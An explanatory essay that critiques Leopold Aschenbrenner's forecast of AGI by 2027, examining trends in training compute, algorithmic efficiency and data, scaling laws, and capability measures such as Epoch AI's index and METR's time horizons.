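# The critique of forecasting AGI by extending straight lines on log plots

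## How the forecast gets from trend lines to AGI by 2027

Forecasters of artificial intelligence commonly measure how fast its inputs have grown, above all the computing power used in training, and assume that they will keep growing at the same rate. Such growth forms a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, and the forecaster extends that line. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team, made a prominent forecast this way in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series posted in June 2024, arguing that AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the lines may bend, that training data may run out, and that nobody knows how computing power converts into ability.

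Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in the forecast because he later founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios warned readers of that interest in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. He has not retreated from the forecast since. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, reports that he gave investors the 2028 date in a letter of 24 November 2026. The original forecast's deadline is the end of 2027, still a year away.

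He defines AGI as an AI system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. In places he also describes a system that could do nearly any job a person can do remotely, which is a harder standard to meet. His argument relies on the narrower definition, because he thinks automated AI research would quickly lead to the broader capabilities.

### Why steady growth makes a straight line

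Suppose a quantity grows tenfold every two years. It goes from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000, and on ordinary graph paper the early values lie flat along the bottom while the last one shoots off the top. A log plot spaces its vertical axis by equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much height as the step from 100 to 1,000. Every two-year period now lifts the curve by the same distance, and the curve becomes a straight line. In symbols, let $C_0$ be the amount at a starting date $t_0$, and let $g$ be the number of tenfold steps a year. Then $C(t) = C_0 \cdot 10^{g(t-t_0)}$, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

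$$\log_{10} C(t) = \log_{10} C_0 + g\,(t - t_0),$$

which is the equation of a line with slope $g$.

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. A slope of 0.5 OOMs a year means growing about 3.2-fold every year and 100-fold every four years. For comparison, Aschenbrenner puts Moore's law, a rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, at 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade.

The plot doesn't show why the growth rate has been constant or when it might change. Any quantity that has grown at a steady percentage rate appears as a straight line on a log plot, even if it is about to level off.

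### Counting the OOMs

Aschenbrenner makes the forecast in the first chapter of the series, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. His method is to "count the OOMs" between one generation of models and the next. He starts with physical compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, he gives about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 in 2020, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023. He reads this as a rise of 3.5 to 4 OOMs in four years.

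That is nearly twice as steep as the line he extends. He says the compute behind leading models grew by about 0.5 OOM a year over the past decade and a half. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was unusual, two OOMs in a single year, because OpenAI was moving from a small experiment to a whole data centre. Still, his figure of 0.5 looks low, if anything. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* finds growth of four to five times a year, or 0.60 to 0.70 OOM, in data running to May 2024. Epoch AI now gives roughly five times a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six.

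Better methods also raise algorithmic efficiency, which means a developer needs less compute to reach the same performance. A method that needs only a tenth of the compute counts as a gain of 1 OOM. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the two slopes add on a log plot. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic efficiency also grows by about 0.5 OOM a year, which brings growth in effective compute to about 1 OOM a year.

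Aschenbrenner's evidence for the second 0.5 comes from two studies. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that better algorithms double effective compute for image recognition about every nine months, or 0.40 OOM a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a similar model to about 230 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, or 0.43 OOM a year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 0.80 to 0.25 OOM a year. Adding the central estimate to Epoch AI's figure for physical compute gives between 1.0 and 1.1 OOM a year, close to Aschenbrenner's total of 1.0, because the errors in his two round numbers are in opposite directions and roughly cancel.

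The addition assumes that an algorithmic gain is worth the same multiple at every scale. Ho and colleagues noted that some innovations help only in large models. Their trend implies a gain of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023, but they did not observe a gain of even 10,000 times anywhere in their data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also found that gains depend on scale. At the performance of a very small transformer (the design behind today's language models), all the tested innovations together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about eight compared with the older LSTM design. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from LSTM to transformer alone made up 72% of the measured gain in logarithmic terms. 0.5 OOM a year may be a fair average over a decade that contained one very large step, but it is a less reliable guide to any particular four years.

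Aschenbrenner uses both slopes to estimate the size of the last jump and the next one. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, he estimates 3.5 to 4 OOMs from physical compute and 1 to 2 from algorithmic progress, for a total of 4.5 to 6. From GPT-4 to the end of 2027, he thinks 2 more OOMs of physical compute are very likely and 3 are plausible, and he expects 1 to 3 from algorithms. That adds up to 3 to 6, and his best guess is about 5.

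Reconstructing the best guess requires choosing a starting date. Four years at 1 OOM a year gives 4 OOMs. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and counting from then to the end of 2027 gives about 4.75. Counting from the end of the main training run in 2022 gives at least 5. The choice matters because 4 OOMs is 10,000 times GPT-4's effective compute and 5 is 100,000 times.

Small errors in the slope compound in the same way. An error of 0.1 OOM a year puts the forecast off by a factor of 1.26 after one year and a factor of 3 after 4.75 years.

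| Combined slope (OOM a year) | OOMs from March 2023 to end of 2027 | Multiple of GPT-4's effective compute | When the total passes 4.75 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 6,300 | early 2029 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 19,000 | mid-2028 |
| 1.0 | 4.75 | 56,000 | end of 2027 |
| 1.1 | 5.2 | 170,000 | mid-2027 |
| 1.2 | 5.7 | 500,000 | early 2027 |

The forecast's errors look smaller in the last column than in the third, because a threefold error in compute shifts the date by only about six months. An error in the second decimal place of a slope therefore matters little. But the data also allow larger errors, which matter more. The interval that Ho and colleagues give for algorithmic progress alone spans about 2.6 OOMs over 4.75 years.

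### Unhobbling

The third ingredient, which Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling," has no trend line. It consists of changes that release abilities a model already has. For example, a model that must answer a hard mathematics problem immediately will do badly, but it does much better once its developers let it work step by step. Unhobbling also includes training on human feedback, access to tools such as a web browser, longer working memory, and software that lets a model plan and check its own work.

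*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques for improving models after training and translated each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the extra training compute that would have improved performance by the same amount. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute and some more than twentyfold, usually for under 1% of the original training cost. These gains are specific to the task, however, so a tenfold gain in mathematics from one technique and a tenfold gain in web research from another do not combine into a hundredfold gain on any task.

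Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling the "hardest to quantify" of his three categories. He gives it no annual rate and leaves it out of his main graph, as he notes in the caption, but he guesses that it is of roughly the same magnitude as the other two. In one of his examples, GPT-4 could think coherently for some hundreds of tokens (word fragments), the equivalent of a few minutes of human work, while a model that could use millions would have the equivalent of months. Using a conversion rate from an experiment on the board game Hex, he suggests that this increase might be equivalent to 3 orders of magnitude of training compute, more than half of the 5 that he counts.

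On Aschenbrenner's own account, five more orders of magnitude of effective compute would yield a very clever chatbot. To get a "drop-in remote worker", he needs models that can learn the context of a job as a new employee does, work on a project for weeks and operate a computer. The forecast therefore depends on a series of engineering successes as well as on the trend lines, and he expects those successes for other reasons. He leaves out this part of his argument when he writes that the forecast requires only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

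### From compute to ability

The lines so far track inputs. To reach AGI, Aschenbrenner has to say what the inputs buy, and here he leans on scaling laws, fitted formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as compute, data and model size grow. The usual form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it, is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text), $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. If both axes are logarithmic, the part of the loss above the floor falls along a straight line.

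In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) established that a language model's loss falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.050, provided that the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. Each OOM (a tenfold increase in compute) then cuts the loss by about 11%, and five OOMs cut it by about 44%. They saw no bend in the trend at the upper end of their data but said that one must come before the loss reaches zero. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) adds that such fits usually hold the architecture and training data fixed, and that their coefficients can change when those do.

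This straight line is easy to confuse with the earlier ones, but its vertical axis shows prediction error and neither axis shows time. A 44% cut in prediction error is precise, but nobody can tell from it whether a model could do a research engineer's job.

In a footnote, Aschenbrenner calls it a misconception that scaling holds only for loss, and cites OpenAI's finding that performance on coding problems also improved regularly over six orders of magnitude of compute. He says that finding such a trend is usually a matter of choosing "the right log-log graph". That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks ability changes at random as compute grows, but it does not establish which point on the graph corresponds to the ability of an AI researcher.

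For that he uses a ladder of school ages. GPT-2, which could string together a few plausible sentences, was a preschooler. GPT-3 was an elementary-school pupil, and GPT-4, which could write code and do well in college entrance exams, was a smart high-schooler. If 4.5 to 6 OOMs plus some unhobbling carried models from preschool to the end of high school, then about 5 more OOMs plus more unhobbling should carry them as far again, likely to models that "can outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field". He grants that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed". Stripped of the ladder, the argument has three premises:

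1. Physical compute and algorithmic efficiency stay on their lines, adding about 5 OOMs of effective compute between GPT-4 and the end of 2027.
2. Effective compute maps steadily onto ability, so a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 brings a comparable gain in ability.
3. The distance from GPT-4 to AGI is about one more such gain, given enough unhobbling to turn a chatbot into an agent.

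If all three premises hold, AGI arrives by about the end of 2027. Each premise has less data behind it than the one before. Researchers have years of data on the first, and good data on loss and some benchmarks for the second. The third rests almost entirely on the ladder of school ages, which ranks models but doesn't measure how far apart they are. The second premise also requires the next jump to be as large as the last one. Aschenbrenner's best guess is that large, but the bottom of his range, 3 OOMs, is between half and two-thirds the size of the last jump.

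### What the essay already concedes

Aschenbrenner attaches no probability to his forecast, and his confidence varies. He writes "We are on course for AGI by 2027", and soon afterwards, "the error bars are large." His caveats are substantive. He sees "a very real chance things stall out" if developers cannot get past the data wall, where a shortage of useful human-written text limits further training. Unhobbling might achieve less than he hopes and produce expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers. The decade-long trendlines might break. He adds that a breakthrough could bring AGI sooner.

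He also does not expect the lines to continue forever. In an addendum he argues that people should spread their uncertainty about AGI over OOMs of effective compute rather than calendar years, and that this decade is passing through OOMs faster than later decades can. Spending on a single cluster can rise to perhaps a trillion dollars before it strains the economy. Chip designers can specialise their hardware for AI only once, and algorithmic progress should slow once most of the available talent is already working on it. He therefore expects a "slow slog" after the early 2030s, and writes that if the present build-up has not produced AGI within five to ten years, "it might be a long way out."

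## Whether compute, algorithms and data stay on their lines

Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on having enough training data and on effective compute continuing to rise by about one order of magnitude a year, half from bigger training runs and half from better methods. This premise is the easiest to check, and there are now two and a half years of new evidence to check it against.

### Compute

*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that land-use rules, energy supply and the time it takes to build data centres would slow the growth in chips. It also argued that unless GPT-5 could itself do research, most gains after it would have to come from software. Aschenbrenner also foresaw high costs but expected companies to pay them. He estimated that two more orders of magnitude of compute after GPT-4 would require a cluster costing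 tens of billions of dollars, and that three would require one costing more than $100 billion.

In June 2025 a writer on the forum LessWrong checked the essay's numbers. The writer started each line at GPT-4, read off its value for mid-2025, and compared that with public estimates, mostly from Epoch AI's census of large models. xAI's Grok 3 was 0.3 to 0.4 OOM above the compute line. Other models fell below it, by 0.24 OOM for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 0.2 to 0.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, and 0.76 for Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth. The largest training clusters were 0.17 to 0.5 OOM behind. Total investment was on track, with four technology companies planning about $320 billion of capital spending for 2025 against a line at $300 billion. The writer concluded that the predicted pace had roughly held.

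That verdict rests on uncertain estimates. Epoch AI calls its estimate of Claude Opus 4's training compute "speculative" and thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would put the model 0.1 to 0.7 OOM below the line. The auditor suggested that Behemoth's gap might nearly disappear after counting overheads, but did not add the same overheads to GPT-4, where the line starts. A commenter pointed out that Meta had used 32,000 H100 chips for Llama 4, not the 100,000 or more in the audit.

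The largest clusters have since caught up with Aschenbrenner's projection. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that the record computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 0.5 OOM a year, almost exactly Aschenbrenner's slope. By November 2026 the record-holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Aschenbrenner had expected about a million in 2026. Spending has grown too. Epoch AI, in *Our latest work*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

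A big data centre does not guarantee a big training run, though, because its owner can also use the chips for experiments or to serve customers. Starting from GPT-4's roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, growth of 0.5 OOM a year implies a largest run of about 1.5 × 10²⁷ by December 2026. The largest run Epoch AI had listed by mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it was 0.2 OOM above the line, or about five months' growth. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, some fifty million times GPT-1's 18 quintillion. That multiple implies about 9 × 10²⁶, which is 0.2 OOM below the line's value for December 2026.

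Costs give a rough check on the growth of training compute. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to show that by July 2026 the most expensive training run had cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's, a rise of 0.3 OOM a year. The amount of computing a dollar buys also grows by about 0.17 OOM a year, on Epoch AI's figures. Adding the two rates suggests that training compute grew by about 0.47 OOM a year.

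If the largest training run had instead grown fivefold a year since GPT-4, the rate Epoch AI gives for frontier language models since 2020, it would now use about 8.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nine times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. Aschenbrenner's forecast of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year looked low when he wrote it, but it has turned out to be more accurate than the fivefold rate, unless a lab is keeping a very large run secret.

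Growth between those points was uneven. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 had six months earlier. Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), attributes this to a change in how labs divide compute between pretraining and post-training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict a very large body of text. Post-training then refines the model, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. Until 2024, labs typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and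 $2 million on post-training.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data, while Anthropic was beating it at coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI's Josh You, who believes OpenAI saw it as a disaster that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

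Bigger pretraining runs still improved models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted a trend to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as the trend predicted for a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Labs had found cheaper ways to improve their models. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and according to the New York Times figure, it used about four times as much.

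However, the largest runs no longer reliably produce the best models. Epoch AI noted that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far less, and that some of these had advanced the frontier of capabilities. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the disclosure in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who writes compute estimates on LessWrong, replied there that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models.

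| Training run | Estimated FLOP | Aschenbrenner's line | Gap in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | −0.24 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (mid-2025, unfinished) | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | −0.76 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | +0.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ (December 2026) | −0.2 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ (December 2026) | −1.2 or lower |

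Physical compute is close to its trend line if the line tracks the largest training run, but less than a tenth of the projected level if the line tracks a typical leading model. The second reading counts against the premise about compute but not obviously against the forecast date, because labs that reach the frontier with a fifteenth of the expected compute must be making up the difference in some other way.

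The line for the largest training run could still bend before the end of 2027. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, or 0.40 OOM, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading labs can outgrow that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI thinks, in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, that they may use up much of that room within a few years. Their growth would then depend on total chip production, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

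Training time is another limit. Runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which they make little economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would still grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, or by 0.55 OOM. These limits could slow Epoch AI's steeper trend well before they affect Aschenbrenner's.

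### Algorithms

Nobody can read algorithmic efficiency off a meter. Ho and colleagues inferred it from published models of different dates by putting time into a scaling law, roughly like this:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{\left(N e^{a(t-t_0)}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D e^{b(t-t_0)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the floor on the loss. The exponentials increase the effective values of $N$ and $D over time. If a 2022 model predicts text better than a 2018 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the exponentials account for the difference. Training compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so $a + b$ is the rate at which better methods raise effective compute.

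The formula gives small and large models from the same year the same bonus, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the biggest gain, the switch to transformers, grew with scale. Adding the compute and efficiency lines as if they were independent will therefore underestimate the effect of a slowdown in compute growth. Suppose that 0.2 of the measured 0.43 OOM a year of efficiency growth exists only because training runs were growing, and that compute growth then halves from 0.5 to 0.25. Efficiency growth would fall to 0.33, and the total would drop to 0.58 OOM a year, not the 0.68 expected if the lines were independent.

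Aschenbrenner responds to worries about the supply of new ideas by arguing that individual discoveries look random but the long-run trend is regular. He grants that improvements get harder to find, but expects labs to offset this by hiring more researchers and spending more. The LessWrong auditor tried to test the claim by multiplying cautious estimates of the gains from new optimisers (1.5×), sparse models that use only part of their network for each token (2×) and better data (1.2×). The product was about 3.5×, or 10× using the most generous published numbers, and the auditor reported a midpoint near 0.55 OOM a year.

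The auditor mistakenly spread the gains over 15 months, when 27 months had passed since GPT-4's release. Over 27 months, the range is 0.24 to 0.44 OOM a year. A commenter also distrusted the optimiser savings, because many new optimisers are said to bring large savings but few are used in big training runs. Without those savings, the cautious estimate falls to 0.17 OOM a year. Public evidence from that period therefore supports slower progress than the audit reported, though labs had long since stopped publishing their best methods.

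McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the unpublished methods matter a great deal. A model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP used less than five times GPT-4's compute, so most of the improvement since GPT-4 must have come from better methods and data. Nesov guesses that new pretraining techniques in 2026 raised effective compute about threefold, as much in one step as Aschenbrenner's algorithmic line rises in a year. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of all AI progress to algorithms. Epoch AI still says that "the story is dominated by scale", and Ho and colleagues found that compute contributed more than algorithms in their data, which end in 2023.

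The disagreement is partly about which compute to count. Researchers need compute to find better algorithms, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or to serving users. Models seem to need little compute and algorithms seem to improve quickly if only the final run is counted, but counting the whole budget shows that this progress took a great deal of compute. Under either count, a shortage of chips would slow both compute growth and algorithmic progress.

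### Data

Aschenbrenner is most worried about data. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the internet, holds over 100 trillion tokens raw and perhaps 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Labs can train on the same text repeatedly, but he cites research in which this stopped helping after about 16 passes.

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), an article for the national-security site Lawfare, argues that Aschenbrenner does not take his own worry about running out of data seriously enough. Kannegieter cites a median date of 2028 for the exhaustion of high-quality public text. He adds that copyright lawsuits might take away text that labs already use, that machine-written text might contaminate the rest, and that much expert knowledge is never written down. He also accuses Aschenbrenner of several leaps of faith.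 He argues that language models cannot reason and make things up, and that comparing GPT-4 with a bright high-schooler hides both faults.

Developers could run short of public text around 2028. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human text, adjusted for quality and repetition, is about 300 trillion tokens, twenty times what Llama 3 used. Developers usually enlarge the model and its data together, so the need for data grows with the square root of compute. Twenty times the data therefore supports 400 times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model, or about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Aschenbrenner's compute line reaches that level at the end of 2028, a year after his deadline. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives similar timing. It finds that a 2026 model has enough data, while a 2028 model at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP needs 4.5 times as much as is available. He has since lowered his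 compute estimates, which would postpone the shortage. These estimates cover text in general, and specialised text such as code could run short sooner.

Aschenbrenner's main reply is an analogy with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. It first imitated human games and then improved by playing millions of games against itself. If language models could do the equivalent, they would generate their own training material. Kannegieter makes the good point that Go has a clear winner, while most real tasks offer no such signal to learn from. He also asks how anyone would know whether synthetic data represented the world when there are no real data to compare them with.

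In September 2024, within weeks of Kannegieter's article, OpenAI released its first reasoning models. They learn from problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and code. The model writes out many attempts, a program marks the final answers, and the training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. The model starts from human text, but it generates the new training material itself. This solved the reward problem for tasks that a machine can mark, but Kannegieter's objection still largely applies to other tasks.

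Reinforcement learning is better described as a new line than as a continuation of the old one. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, reports a comparison of OpenAI models that Anthropic published. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A plot of pretraining progress would not show what made o1 better.

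The new line also started much steeper. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could scale this kind of training tenfold every four months. But it started at about a hundredth of pretraining compute, so at that pace it would match pretraining in eight months and could then grow only as fast as the total budget. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* therefore treats the catch-up as a possible one-time boost, worth less than a year of progress on the longer trend. Labs also need good tasks and automatic graders, which people need time to build.

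Aschenbrenner names reinforcement learning both as a way through the data wall and, under unhobbling, as a way to teach models to plan and correct their errors. Anyone scoring his forecast has to avoid counting the same advance twice.

Progress in pretraining has sped up again. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight segments to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older.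 Aschenbrenner's main graph counts only base models, which have had pretraining and nothing else. A steady rise of 1 OOM a year in their effective compute is hard to reconcile with three nearly flat years at OpenAI.

The bend may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it. OpenAI concedes that its test set is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens partway through the series. However, Anthropic's figures for recent models are consistent with the bend. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's loss curve in reply, and 机器之心 notes that an unreleased model from November 2026 sits well below its predecessors on that curve. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's numbers as proof that pretraining has not plateaued.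 A shortage of text may still stop pretraining from improving models, but it had not done so by November 2026.

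## Whether more compute means proportionally more ability

Even if effective compute stays on its line, the forecast also depends on ability rising at a steady rate with compute. Scaling laws do not establish that it will. As the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *AI scaling myths* (2024), these laws predict a model's error on text, not its skills. Gary Marcus criticized the same assumption, among several others, in a post he wrote the day after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared.

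### Marcus's objections of June 2024

Marcus, in *AGI by 2027?*, denied that GPT-4 was equivalent to a smart high-schooler. He said it did some things better and some worse, "very few reliably", and that he would not have hired it as a lifeguard or a restaurant worker even if it had a robot body. He added that high-schoolers also do original work, such as science-fair projects. This was a fair description of GPT-4, and Aschenbrenner had called his own comparison of models to school ages flawed. But AI research doesn't require the ability to work as a lifeguard, and the point about original work applies less to GPT-4's successors. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported that the company's systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities and judged which ideas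 to pursue.

Marcus also complained that the graph ignored the unsolved problems of hallucination, planning, reasoning, and limits on data and energy. This was overstated, since Aschenbrenner had discussed the limits on data at length. Models have since learned to plan and reason well enough to finish software jobs that take a person hours. The complaint about reliability has held up better, and Marcus later made it his main argument.

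His claim that progress was "already behind the curve" has held up worst. He wrote that GPT-4 existed in August 2022 and that no 2024 model had improved on it by as much as it had improved on the best model of 2020. His argument was reasonable at the time, and OpenAI's nearly flat pretraining loss in those years supports it. But according to Understanding AI, the length of software task that a model can complete half the time rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, an eightfold gain. By February 2026 it was about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 180 times the figure for GPT-4.

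The objection that has held up best is to the second vertical axis of Aschenbrenner's main graph, which shows effective compute on the left and school ages on the right. Marcus called the relation between the two arbitrary. He went too far in calling every data point imaginary, since the compute figures are estimates of real quantities, but the school ages are not measurements. Their placement assumes that the step from high-schooler to AI researcher takes about as much compute as the steps before it, which is what the forecast was supposed to show.

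Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran writer on the dangers of AI, says nobody knows how far along this axis human-level research lies. If it lies 5 OOMs beyond GPT-4, a line rising 1 OOM a year reaches it in early 2028. If it lies 8 OOMs beyond, the line reaches it in 2031 at the earliest, about when Aschenbrenner expects growth to slow. Better estimates of the slope would not show which distance is correct.

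### Why scores rank models without measuring the gaps

Replacing the school ages with test scores only partly helps. Suppose one model scores 40% on a mathematics exam and another scores 60%. The second is probably better at mathematics, but it isn't 50% better. The difference in ability between them also need not equal the difference between models scoring 60% and 80%, which depends on how hard the remaining questions are.

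Epoch AI tries to get around the limits of any single test by combining many into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI fits all of these values together to best reproduce the observed scores. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If $a_b$ is 1, a model one unit stronger scores 73%, and a model two units stronger scores 88%.

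The fit treats the step from 50% to 73% as equal to the step from 73% to 88% because of the curve chosen. A different S-shaped curve could fit about as well and give nearly the same ranking, but with different gaps. The units are also arbitrary. Epoch AI originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150 because it changed the scale.

Even the ranking of models can depend on the choice of tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranked GPT-6 Astra first overall with a score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

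METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the human completion time of tasks that the model completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculates it from 228 software tasks, each with written instructions and a program that marks the answer. Engineers typically make about four attempts at a task, and METR averages the times of the successful ones, using the geometric mean. For 29% of the tasks it lacks usable timings and substitutes an expert's figure. It then runs each model on the tasks repeatedly and fits the curve

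$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t,$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, $\alpha$ is the model's strength, and $\beta$ is how fast success falls with each doubling of length. At $p = 0.5$ the left side is zero, so the horizon is $t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

This is nearly Epoch AI's equation, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. If $\alpha$ rises linearly, $t_{50}$ rises exponentially. The table shows both versions of the same results. The figure for OpenAI's o3 comes from Kwa and colleagues, and those for the two Claude models come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

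| Model | 50% time horizon | The same result as an index (log₂ of minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | 2.0 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 110 minutes | 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | about 5 hours | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 9.5 |

The horizon grew by about 50 minutes a year between GPT-4 and o3 and by about 310 minutes a year between o3 and Opus 4.5, so progress measured in minutes seems to have become six times as fast. On the index, it grew by 2.3 points a year in the first period and 2.4 in the second, which is close to a straight line. Opus 4.6 lies above that line, but its 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes the line's value of about 7 hours. Its gain over Opus 4.5 was larger in hours than all earlier gains combined, but was 1.3 points on the index.

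Nguyen and Fithian found that the index, too, has steps of unequal difficulty. They reanalysed METR's data for 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

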